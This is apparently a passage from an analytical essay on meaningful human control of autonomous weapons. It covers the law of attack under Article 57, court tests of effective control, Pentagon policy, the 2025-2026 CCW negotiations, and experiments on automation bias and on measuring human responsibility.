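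In Trabucco's example, a drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks for permission to strike. It fires while the operator is still deliberating, and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco says that people who ask only about the operator's control overlook the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas. She is right that the planner had more power over the result. If he had ruled out strikes on vehicles within a minute's drive of houses, the six would have lived. But the developers, the planner and the operator could all have done their jobs conscientiously without any of them deciding to attack that vehicle at that moment. Trabucco does not claim that human involvement at each stage must amount to meaningful human control. Her account works better as a guide to where people can prevent mistakes than as a substitute for the decision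 to attack.

Requiring human control over each attack still allows one decision to cover several objects. Suppose a captain switches on her ship's automatic guns for ten minutes, with missiles approaching over open sea and no airliner nearby. She knows fairly well what the guns will shoot at, so her order can reasonably cover all of it. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated systems mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. If the captain instead leaves the guns on for a week beside a civilian air route, her order also covers aircraft that had not taken off when she gave it.

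## What courts, treaties and draft rules count as control

Armies had legal duties to decide carefully and to stop in time long before anyone proposed rules for autonomous weapons. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the modern law on attacks, imposes both. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack they expect to harm civilians excessively. An attack already under way "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

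### Verifying and cancelling

An officer who skipped the checks cannot defend herself by pointing out that somebody could still have called off the strike, so the power to cancel does not satisfy Article 57 by itself. But the article does not require a person to approve each target either. People have to verify only what is feasible, which Britain and several other states, on joining the treaty, took to mean what is practicable in the circumstances. Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. A commander whose weapon gave her only ten seconds for checks therefore has a poor excuse if she could have used one that gave her an hour. If she had no other weapon and missiles were on their way, she may have a good case that nothing more was feasible.

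The difference in wording between the two duties supports Smith. The clause on verifying names the people responsible, but the clause on cancelling is in the passive voice and names nobody. The Red Cross committee's 1987 commentary on the treaty applies the cancelling clause mainly to those who carry out the attack, and in 1977 the drafters can only have been thinking of people. But the clause does not prevent an army from using a device to cancel an attack. A missile that aborts when it detects a red cross would help its owner comply. Article 57 is therefore compatible with the two-key rule, though it does not require it.

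The duty to cancel an attack depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. In April 1999 a NATO aircrew fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found no basis for investigating the first bomb, since the crew had almost no time to recognise the train. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second, but they agreed not to recommend an investigation.

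The crew had someone watching a screen and could steer the weapon, but for the first bomb this was not enough. The second bomb raised a harder question because the crew had to make a new decision to release it. A weapon that goes from one target to the next by itself removes that new decision, which is the point at which a lawyer would ask what the crew knew.

### What courts mean by effective control

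Courts use "effective control" for two quite different relationships, neither of them between a person and a weapon, so the term fits this debate less well than it seems to.

In criminal law, control is part of command responsibility, the rule that a superior can be guilty because of crimes her subordinates commit. Prosecutors must show that she had effective control over them, that she knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and that she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Control in this sense is the power to check what others do, so a general who could have stopped the guards but never tried would still have had effective control over them.

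The International Court of Justice used the same two words in 1986 for something much more demanding. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed them. It held that this support, even together with help in selecting targets and planning operations, did not make the contras' crimes American acts. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which the contras committed the crimes. (The court did hold it responsible for what it had done itself, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.)

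In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal found this test too strict. It was hearing the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, and had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. The judges held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as fund or equip it, but need not order any particular attack.

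| Test | What the controller must have | What a court uses it to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control over subordinates (Čelebići) | The material ability to prevent or punish their crimes | Whether a superior is guilty of failing to act |
| Effective control over operations (Nicaragua) | Direction of the particular operation, or the power to enforce how fighters carry it out | Whether fighters' acts count as the state's own |
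| Overall control (Tadić) | A part in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, besides support | Whether a war is international and, in the tribunal's view, whether the group's acts are the state's |

An operator with a veto would roughly pass the Čelebići test, though she cannot punish a machine. She would struggle to pass the Nicaragua test if she only watched. A commander who sends munitions after "rocket launchers" across 2,000 square kilometres resembles the state in Tadić, because she plans the campaign and supplies the means but doesn't order individual strikes. A government that promises to keep its weapons "under effective control" could therefore be making either a modest promise or a very strict one.

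It would be a mistake to apply one of these tests to weapons. Courts developed them for states' dealings with other people, who have their own aims and may commit crimes that nobody ordered. A munition has no such independence. If an army fires one, the state is responsible under the ordinary rules for its army's conduct, and no court needs to ask about overall control. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by the lawyer Masoud Zamani, argues that it would also be a mistake to use the two tests for states to decide whether an individual aided a crime. Zamani sees the same confusion when people treat meaningful human control, a principle for organising rules, as an instruction for the battlefield. He would put most of the effort into legal reviews of new weapons. His warning about borrowing is sound, but his remedy goes too far, because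 a review before purchase cannot establish whether there is a train on the bridge at the time of an attack.

### Being liable for not stopping

Command responsibility can seem to support the veto rule, because if the law punishes a commander for failing to stop an attack, it may treat that failure as a way of deciding.

The tribunals' statute listed ordering a crime and failing to prevent one as separate grounds of guilt. In 2003 the appeal judges stressed that a superior who fails to prevent a crime is charged with neglecting her duty to exercise control, not with her subordinates' crimes. The International Court of Justice made the same distinction for states in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It held that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had broken its duty to prevent genocide by failing to use its influence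 over the Bosnian Serb leadership. The court also rejected the Tadić test as a basis for state responsibility.

Liability for an omission also arises after something has gone wrong. An auditor may have to pay damages for missing a fraud, but the company still needs somebody to authorise its payments and can't treat the auditor's failure to object as authorisation. Her liability gives her a reason to check the payments. Similarly, an operator's liability for missing a school bus gives her a reason to watch the screen, but it doesn't mean that she decided to attack the bus or any other vehicle. As in the moral argument, when an operator stays silent, it may be that nobody has decided anything.

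Command responsibility also fits poorly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. It further requires that the superior knew or had reason to know of the crime. Under a veto rule, an operator who never saw the target come up might meet neither requirement, and prosecutors would have to look for another offence or another person to charge. A legislature could create an offence of careless weapons supervision, which might be a good idea, but it would still punish only poor supervision.

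### Drivers who can switch the system off

States have, however, written a treaty that counts the power to stop a machine as control. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. By the 2010s cars could steer and brake for themselves, which made this rule awkward for carmakers. The amendment that Smith criticised, which took effect in 2016, deemed such systems consistent with the driver's duty of control if they met international technical regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off.

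For weapons, the amendment is a precedent for State Y in Crootof's example, whose operator need only be able to veto an attack. It shows that governments can agree to call a veto control, though the word "deemed" suggests that they knew they were stretching the term.

Their reasons do not carry over to weapons. A driver overrides her car to avoid an accident, and if she fails to react, a well-designed car can slow down and stop. An autonomous weapon under a veto rule carries out the attack if its operator fails to react. The driver also shares the danger with her passengers, so she has a reason to pay attention that an operator a thousand miles from the target does not.

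Under the next amendment, in force since July 2022, the convention treats the requirement to have a driver as satisfied while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules, at least on the territory of the state that made those rules. In six years the states moved from requiring a driver in control, to requiring a driver who could take control, to requiring no driver. That may be sensible on a motorway, where the rule was meant to ensure safety, which engineers can measure. People who demand human control over weapons often want something besides safety, and a definition based on an override would not protect that aim for long.

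### The American preference for judgment

The United States has avoided the word "control" in its own policy. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, and the Pentagon kept that requirement when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can revise it without approval from Congress or other countries.

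The United States has since added to its 2018 argument about operators who approve strikes by reflex. In a submission that Zamani quotes, it says that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real problems. It also says that no fixed level of human judgment applies to every context, and suggests that a computer might perform some functions better.

The directive's detailed requirements are stricter than the word "appropriate" suggests. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Smith's position depends on this default. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense may waive this review for urgent military need.

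The directive exempts from that review certain defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases, ships and vehicles, provided that a human operator supervises them and can step in. The Americans thus treat a veto as a reason for lighter scrutiny of a weapon with a narrow job. They do not require anyone to approve each target, for these weapons or for others. An officer can comply with the directive while using a properly reviewed weapon to hunt radars for an afternoon, without seeing any of the radars.

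### The December 2025 draft

The experts in Geneva spent three years on a text that tried to accommodate both words. In December 2025 the draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS declared that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed so that the use and effects of these weapons would comply with international law. It then listed measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- **Command.** A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets.
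- **Limits.** Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements "that LAWS can undertake autonomously".
- **Fixed missions.** The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- **Ending the attack.** People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
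- **Place and target.** The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

This is neither an approval rule nor a veto rule. A human has to assess whether the attack is lawful, but she may do so before the weapon has found anything, since the draft expects it to carry out some engagements autonomously. The last words of the fourth measure mean that nobody has to be able to intervene either. A munition that no one can recall would comply if it destroyed itself after twenty minutes. (The deactivation device need not be in human hands at all, which is one more opening for Smith's machine veto.)

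The effect of the measures therefore depends on how tight the limits are, but the draft set no maximum area or time, as the Red Cross committee's delegate told the expert group. A user could claim to have followed the listed measures in both an eight-hour search over farms and towns and a twenty-minute search of a desert valley. To show that the eight-hour search did not comply, a critic would have to rely on the draft's separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

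The rule on fixed missions, which bars a weapon from rewriting its own mission, could discourage restraint if states drafted it carelessly. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes a later version as an assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission parameters. If a missile detects a red cross on the building it was sent to hit and turns away, it has abandoned its target with no human involved. A lawyer could argue that the planners authorised this in advance, so the missile has stayed within its parameters, and that is surely the better view. It would be simpler to write that a weapon may always stop, but that only a person may widen or redirect its attack.

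### A fight over one sentence

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed new wording for the paragraph on control. He reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment" and added that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, based on the attack's anticipated effects, that the attack will comply with the law. Delegates argued about this for much of an afternoon, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

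Pakistan's delegate thought the phrase "provided they determine" was perhaps a question of grammar, but one "with large consequences". A commander who decided in good faith before launch that the attack would be lawful would meet the requirement, however little power she had over the weapon afterwards. Her determination would then replace control instead of guiding it. Norway made the same objection and tied it to Article 57. The duty of constant care sometimes requires people to reassess as circumstances change, so a decision before activation "would not always" be enough.

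Ireland had proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which it considered contradictory to autonomy and impossible in air defence. Norway answered that the clause meant only that when the law requires a judgment, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

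Israel wanted a weaker requirement. Its delegate objected even to the determination before launch because it could be read as requiring a human decision for every use, which he said the law of armed conflict does not require. He wanted to require only that the use of the weapon comply with the law, and to let each state decide how to achieve that, whether through design, planning or activation.

Suppose that at nine in the morning an officer launches a munition against vehicles in a depot, after checking that no civilians are there. At ten, with the munition still circling, refugees start to shelter among the vehicles. Under the chair's sentence, she complied at nine. Under Israel's version, the test would be whether the attack was lawful, and she would point to what she reasonably knew at launch. Under Norway's version, someone must be able to act at ten if the law then requires a new judgment.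 A recall signal would meet this requirement, and presumably so would setting the munition to expire at half past nine.

Norway has the better reading of Article 57. The duty to cancel an attack would mean little if an army could meet it with an assessment made before the attack began. But the article doesn't clearly oblige an army to use only weapons it can recall, and artillery crews have never been able to recall a shell. Time matters here too, because a shell lands within a minute or two of the last check, and refugees don't usually arrive in that interval.

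Pakistan also explained how its position differed from that of the United States, which had suggested that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including by measures taken before use. If giving effect means only that personnel act with care, the delegate said, then a diligent commander has complied "whatever the system was capable of doing". Acting with care does not give personnel the capacity to control a weapon. A state could train its officers well and still buy weapons they cannot influence.

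Participants also disagreed about where to put the word "human". Greece could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns, and Pakistan feared that "control" alone would suggest that "a machine could control itself". The new phrase is a loss for campaigners but arguably a gain for Smith, who wants people to make the judgment but would let people or machines do the checking. The phrase permits that, but it would also permit an arrangement he would reject, in which a person forms a general judgment about a type of weapon and machines do everything else.

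### What the adopted report requires

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair later said, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the report includes a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them.

This very probably does not amount to a human decision on each target. Israel had just objected to a human determination in each use, and Singapore to anything that implied constant control, and either could have blocked the report. When Turkey rejected constant direct control, it also said that the text lets a weapon act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Turkey's statement binds nobody else, but Norway, which wanted a stronger text, and the ICRC also accepted that control need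 not be constant or direct.

Control may come before the weapon selects its target. As EJIL: Talk! points out, the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do without an operator. A weapon with an approval button meets the definition if it could also work without one. The report regulates such weapons and prohibits only some of them. Most of its limits on area, time and target type would be unnecessary if it required a person to approve every target.

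Whether someone must be able to intervene after launch is less certain. The July draft included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and both the Red Cross committee and Human Rights Watch urged states to keep it. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Even the earlier drafts allowed self-destruction in place of intervention. The safest reading is that the report requires both human judgment about whether an attack will be lawful and some means of limiting the attack. It leaves states a wide choice of means, including a continuous human power to stop the attack.

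According to United Nations records, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that a "specific group of targets" in the definition means a group that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have named only a category, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This is close to the difference between a commander who has seen five launchers and one who orders an attack on any launcher in the province. The second commander has used an autonomous weapon and has to follow the rules for it, but she has not necessarily broken them.

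The report is useful evidence of what governments were willing to have attributed to them after twelve years of talks. It does not establish that a person who judges an attack hours beforehand judges it well, and consensus does not make a killing right. A government may also accept a phrase because it expects to be its only interpreter. Turkey said it took the report's uses of "must" to restate obligations it already had, and denied that they reflected settled customary law.

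### The Red Cross, the campaigners, Washington and Moscow

The sharpest disagreements are about which targets a weapon may select and whether the rules should be legally binding. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for a treaty but listed what it lacked. The ICRC wants a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The organization struggles to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people on its own without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

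The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but the July draft dropped it. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while soldiers are using it. An officer could correctly program it into a weapon as a target, and two hours later it could be taking children home. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so the rule would make it safer to choose targets in advance. It would not protect civilians who live beside the tank.

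The ICRC and several states also argued for a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed from the list as part of the broader idea of "scale". Norway called it a practical way to require reauthorisation. This limit comes closer than any other proposed to restoring a human decision, because if the permitted number is one, each attack needs a new order. The person giving that order might still not know which object the weapon will find.

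| | Human role | Deciding before the weapon selects a target | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | People control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, using every listed measure | Acceptable against objects that are military by nature, never against people | Yes, with negotiations in 2027 |
| Human Rights Watch | Human judgment and human control, with the power to deactivate | Backed a draft that allows it, but wants a ban on targeting people | Yes |
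| United States | Appropriate human judgment, with direct or indirect control | Acceptable | Prefers voluntary norms |
| Russia | Human control in whatever form each state chooses | For each state to decide | No |

Russia's delegate wanted human control in a form that each state chooses, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. A state that defines the requirement for itself can easily avoid breaking it. The American position has more content, because outsiders can compare a weapon with the standard the United States set in a published directive. But both governments oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

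They may be right that existing law covers these weapons. Article 57 applies to an attack by any means, and in December 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. But this does not settle what human control the law requires. In September, Israel found no duty of human determination in the same body of law, while Norway found a duty that may continue after launch. When competent lawyers disagree this much about what a rule requires, knowing that it applies gives an officer little guidance.

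The reference to human rights law was contentious. Israel wanted the text to mention only the law of armed conflict. Others wanted it to mention "international law, in particular" the law of armed conflict. The Americans proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", the wording the chair used when he presented the result. Outside war, human rights law allows the police to kill only when it is strictly necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that selects targets by category cannot make that judgment, so a police force could hardly use one lawfully against people. The ICRC gives this as a further reason for banning such weapons before they spread from armies to the police.

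### The Review Conference

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Expectations had risen in the preceding weeks, when a group of seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Protocols are the convention's binding annexes, one of which, from 1995, bans blinding laser weapons.

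According to the legal news site Jurist, opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented agreement on negotiating a binding treaty, since all 128 parties decide by consensus. On Saturday 21 November the parties instead gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate "an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for meaningful human control, a phrase the experts had come to avoid over three years. The title of Ziegler's (2026) report, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, seems about right.

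Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point* counts a large majority in favour halfway through the conference, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A state that is open to negotiating has not said whether it would accept a duty to approve attacks, to be able to stop them, or only to think about them beforehand. The count is therefore a much better measure of demand for a treaty than of agreement on what it should contain.

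Leaving the legal force open complicates the drafting. Governments will usually accept stronger wording in a document that cannot bind them, so a delegation that wants a strict definition of control might do best to let the others believe the result will be voluntary. A delegation that fears a binding protocol has reason to weaken each sentence now, in case it loses the later argument over legal force. The seven countries could have debated that first, but the experts will instead return to "control and human judgment" in 2027 without knowing whether the text will be binding.

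## Experiments and surveys on approving, vetoing and blaming

Every rule proposed in Geneva depends on how people do the job it gives them. An officer who must approve an attack may approve it without judging it first, and an officer who can stop one may not notice that she should. Psychologists and engineers have studied both problems for decades, at first mostly in aviation.

### Approving in a cockpit, vetoing from a control room

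Researchers on automation call the approval rule *management by consent* and the veto rule *management by exception*.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction in the wrong way. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when short of time. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, especially when it did more than they expected.

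*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review that one of the two researchers wrote in the same year, helps explain this last result. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have shifted from scanning all their instruments to checking the ones that should confirm what they expect. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, for example, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent. Pilots often don't look for the deletion because they don't expect it. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

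An operator who approves a strike could make the same kind of mistake. She might correctly confirm that the truck on the screen is the one she has been following, but not notice that the weapon has also added the vehicle behind it to the target list.

The pilots were professionals doing a familiar job, which makes the result hard to dismiss. But the experiment had no group of pilots with only a veto, so it shows that approval can fail but not that a veto works better. Olson's review gives some reason to doubt that it would. He reports that as automation took over the flying, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have.

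Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had volunteers supervise simulated drones searching for targets, and varied the level of automation, the reliability of the machine's advice and the number of drones. Management by consent clearly outperformed both management by exception and manual control. This supports an approval rule, because it suggests that asking for consent need not slow an operator so much that the mission suffers. But the researchers compared performance, and an operator whose machine gives mostly good advice can perform well by agreeing with nearly all of it.

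A veto also raises a problem of timing that approval avoids, because under an approval rule nothing happens until the operator decides. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a plan to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths, with the air traffic controller stepping in only for exceptions. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of this future system and had them go through situations in it. A controller who steps in early has little justification, since the aircraft may be about to solve the problem themselves. If he waits until the danger is obvious, he may have no time left to solve it. An operator with a veto over a munition that has begun to turn towards a road faces the same problem.

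The wording of a machine's messages may also affect how much people trust it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared a program that gives advice with one that asks for consent, in a simulated task where people and the program labelled targets as friendly or enemy. The advice messages told the operator what the program "thinks" a target is, while the consent messages reported that it had "marked" the target. People distrusted the program most when it gave advice, and *Teammates Instead of Tools* suggests that the tentative wording may have prompted them to ask why. If so, designers of approval screens should perhaps use tentative wording, even though people trust it less.

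### Changing one's mind about a strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known recent experiment on lethal decisions. Participants played the operator of an armed drone sent to 12 destinations. At each destination they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

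The robot disagreed with participants in half of the trials, whether or not they were right, so its opinion gave them no useful information. They did not know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They never learned which of their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

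| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Online participants who heard a disagreement ended up doing worse than chance. Random disagreement has this effect on anyone whose first answer is usually right and who usually gives way.

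The machine's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a wall. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain device that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% of those with a talking humanoid. People's opinion of the machine and confidence in their own answers mattered more. Those who rated the machine as intelligent were more likely to give way. Students who held firm had been about 66% confident in their first answer, compared with about 49% for those who gave way.

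Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly disposed to trust unreliable machines, and add that participants might have been expected to notice that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But participants could not have inferred this from the disagreements alone. If two observers make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, they disagree half the time only if one of them is guessing, and the rate doesn't show which one. The participants had just seen eight pictures flash past and were barely more than half confident on average, so many could reasonably have suspected their own answers. They also had little evidence, because a machine that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four of the 12 trials, and this one disagreed in six.

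The word "overtrust" may therefore be a little unfair to the participants, who had no way of checking the machine. The result is still no less worrying for a rule that requires human approval. Participants had as long as they liked to think and pressed the button themselves every time, yet in most of the disputed cases they followed a random signal.

Sharkey's worry about automation bias concerns people who see the program's choice before making their own. The participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study chose first, and most still gave up their choice when the robot disagreed. The researchers suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, a method that has reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the robot's, and perhaps more deliberation would not have helped,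 because the symbol had gone and they had nothing left to examine.

The participants changed their minds less readily when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, so it was easier for the robot to dissuade them from a strike than to persuade them to make one. This is mildly encouraging for a device that advises against attacks, and it gives some reason to doubt that soldiers will simply override such a device, at least when they never learn which of its warnings were mistaken.

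For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or a machine adviser. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If operators follow the same pattern, a short course on a new weapon's software could leave them more deferential than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and in other ways, and did not follow anyone through a course.

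AI-style labels did not significantly sway the Australian trainee officers in the 2026 study, who could see for themselves what a stranger was carrying. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's assessment. Together, the results suggest that people defer when they have no evidence of their own, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. If so, access to independent evidence would matter more for a weapon's operator than a warning not to trust the machine.

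The subject of the advice may matter as well. *Robots in the moral loop* compared a robot adviser with a human one on military moral dilemmas. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following the robot blindly, but this evidence comes from their own written reasons, and people who follow advice blindly seldom describe it that way. Holbrook's participants might also have given sensible reasons for each change of mind.

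### A formula for the human share

If pressing the button proves little about how much a person contributes, it would be useful to measure her contribution. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to do this and applies it to an autonomous weapon.

Their measure uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome *Z* can take several values, each with probability *p*(*z*), its entropy is

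*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let *Z* be whether the weapon attacks an object, and let *Y* be the machine's classification of that object. Then *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains for somebody who already knows the machine's classification. The human share of responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

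The human share ranges from 0, when the machine's classification always determines whether an attack happens, to 1, when knowing the classification does not reduce the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen.

Suppose a machine examines 100 objects and marks 50 as targets. An operator attacks 45 of the marked objects and 5 of the unmarked ones. She attacks half of all the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know whether the machine marked an object, the chance that she attacks it is either 90% or 10%, and both leave an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 0.47. The table shows other operators.

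| What the operator does | Marked objects attacked | Unmarked objects attacked | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the machine | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.47 |
| Always follows the machine | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Checks everything and refuses one marked school bus | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.07 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 |

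The person who approves at random gets the highest possible score. The one who looked at every object and saved a bus full of children gets 0.07. If the machine had made no mistakes, the same careful operator would have scored 0, exactly like somebody who approved every mark unseen. (An operator who attacks all 100 objects has no score at all, since the formula then divides zero by zero.)

The formula measures how independent a person's choices are from the machine's, not whether they are any good. Douer and Meyer can partly defend this, because when they apply the model to weapons, they assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best use of all her information. Such a person would never decide by tossing a coin. If her choices differ from the machine's, she must have information or priorities that it lacks, so a high score suggests a real contribution.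 But real operators are often tired or badly informed, and their high scores could come from either insight or random error.

Even if its operators are rational, an army could raise their scores by giving them a worse machine. Douer and Meyer measure how well an observer can tell targets from other objects by *sensitivity*, the distance between the average target and the average non-target in standard deviations. They prove that the human share rises with the person's sensitivity and falls as the machine's sensitivity rises. In their worked example, the human share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's.

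The human share also depends on priorities. If the machine's designers worry mainly about missing targets and the operator worries mainly about killing civilians, she will discount many of its alarms, even if it detects targets much better than she does. For a machine three times as sensitive as the person, Douer and Meyer calculate a human share below 10% when their thresholds for attack are similar, and 40% to 50% when the thresholds differ more than tenfold.

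They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This is right if the demand is meant to improve decisions, since a person who knows nothing the machine doesn't has little to add. But her decision can still be necessary in Smith's sense. Under an approval rule, the operator who agrees with every mark has a share of 0, yet there would have been no attacks if she had stayed at home.

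Another measure captures only this necessity. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern score a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made her action decisive. Someone whose order was needed for an attack was already decisive, so *N* is 0 and she scores 1, even if she never looked at the target. An operator who could have vetoed the attack but kept silent also scores 1. Douer and Meyer reject this measure because it applies to a single known past event, while a designer needs an average over future events.

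Neither measure distinguishes an approval from a veto. Douer and Meyer model the two identically and say they differ only in whether a person must act to get the result she has chosen. That holds only because their model leaves out time, so the operator always decides on every object. In the invented example of 1,000 objects, the two rules gave different results only because the operator did not reach all of them.

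### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer then tested the formula on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In a simulated factory task, students in Tel Aviv judged whether each rectangle on a screen represented a sound or a defective item. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two groups overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item. The students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They learned after every trial whether they had been right.

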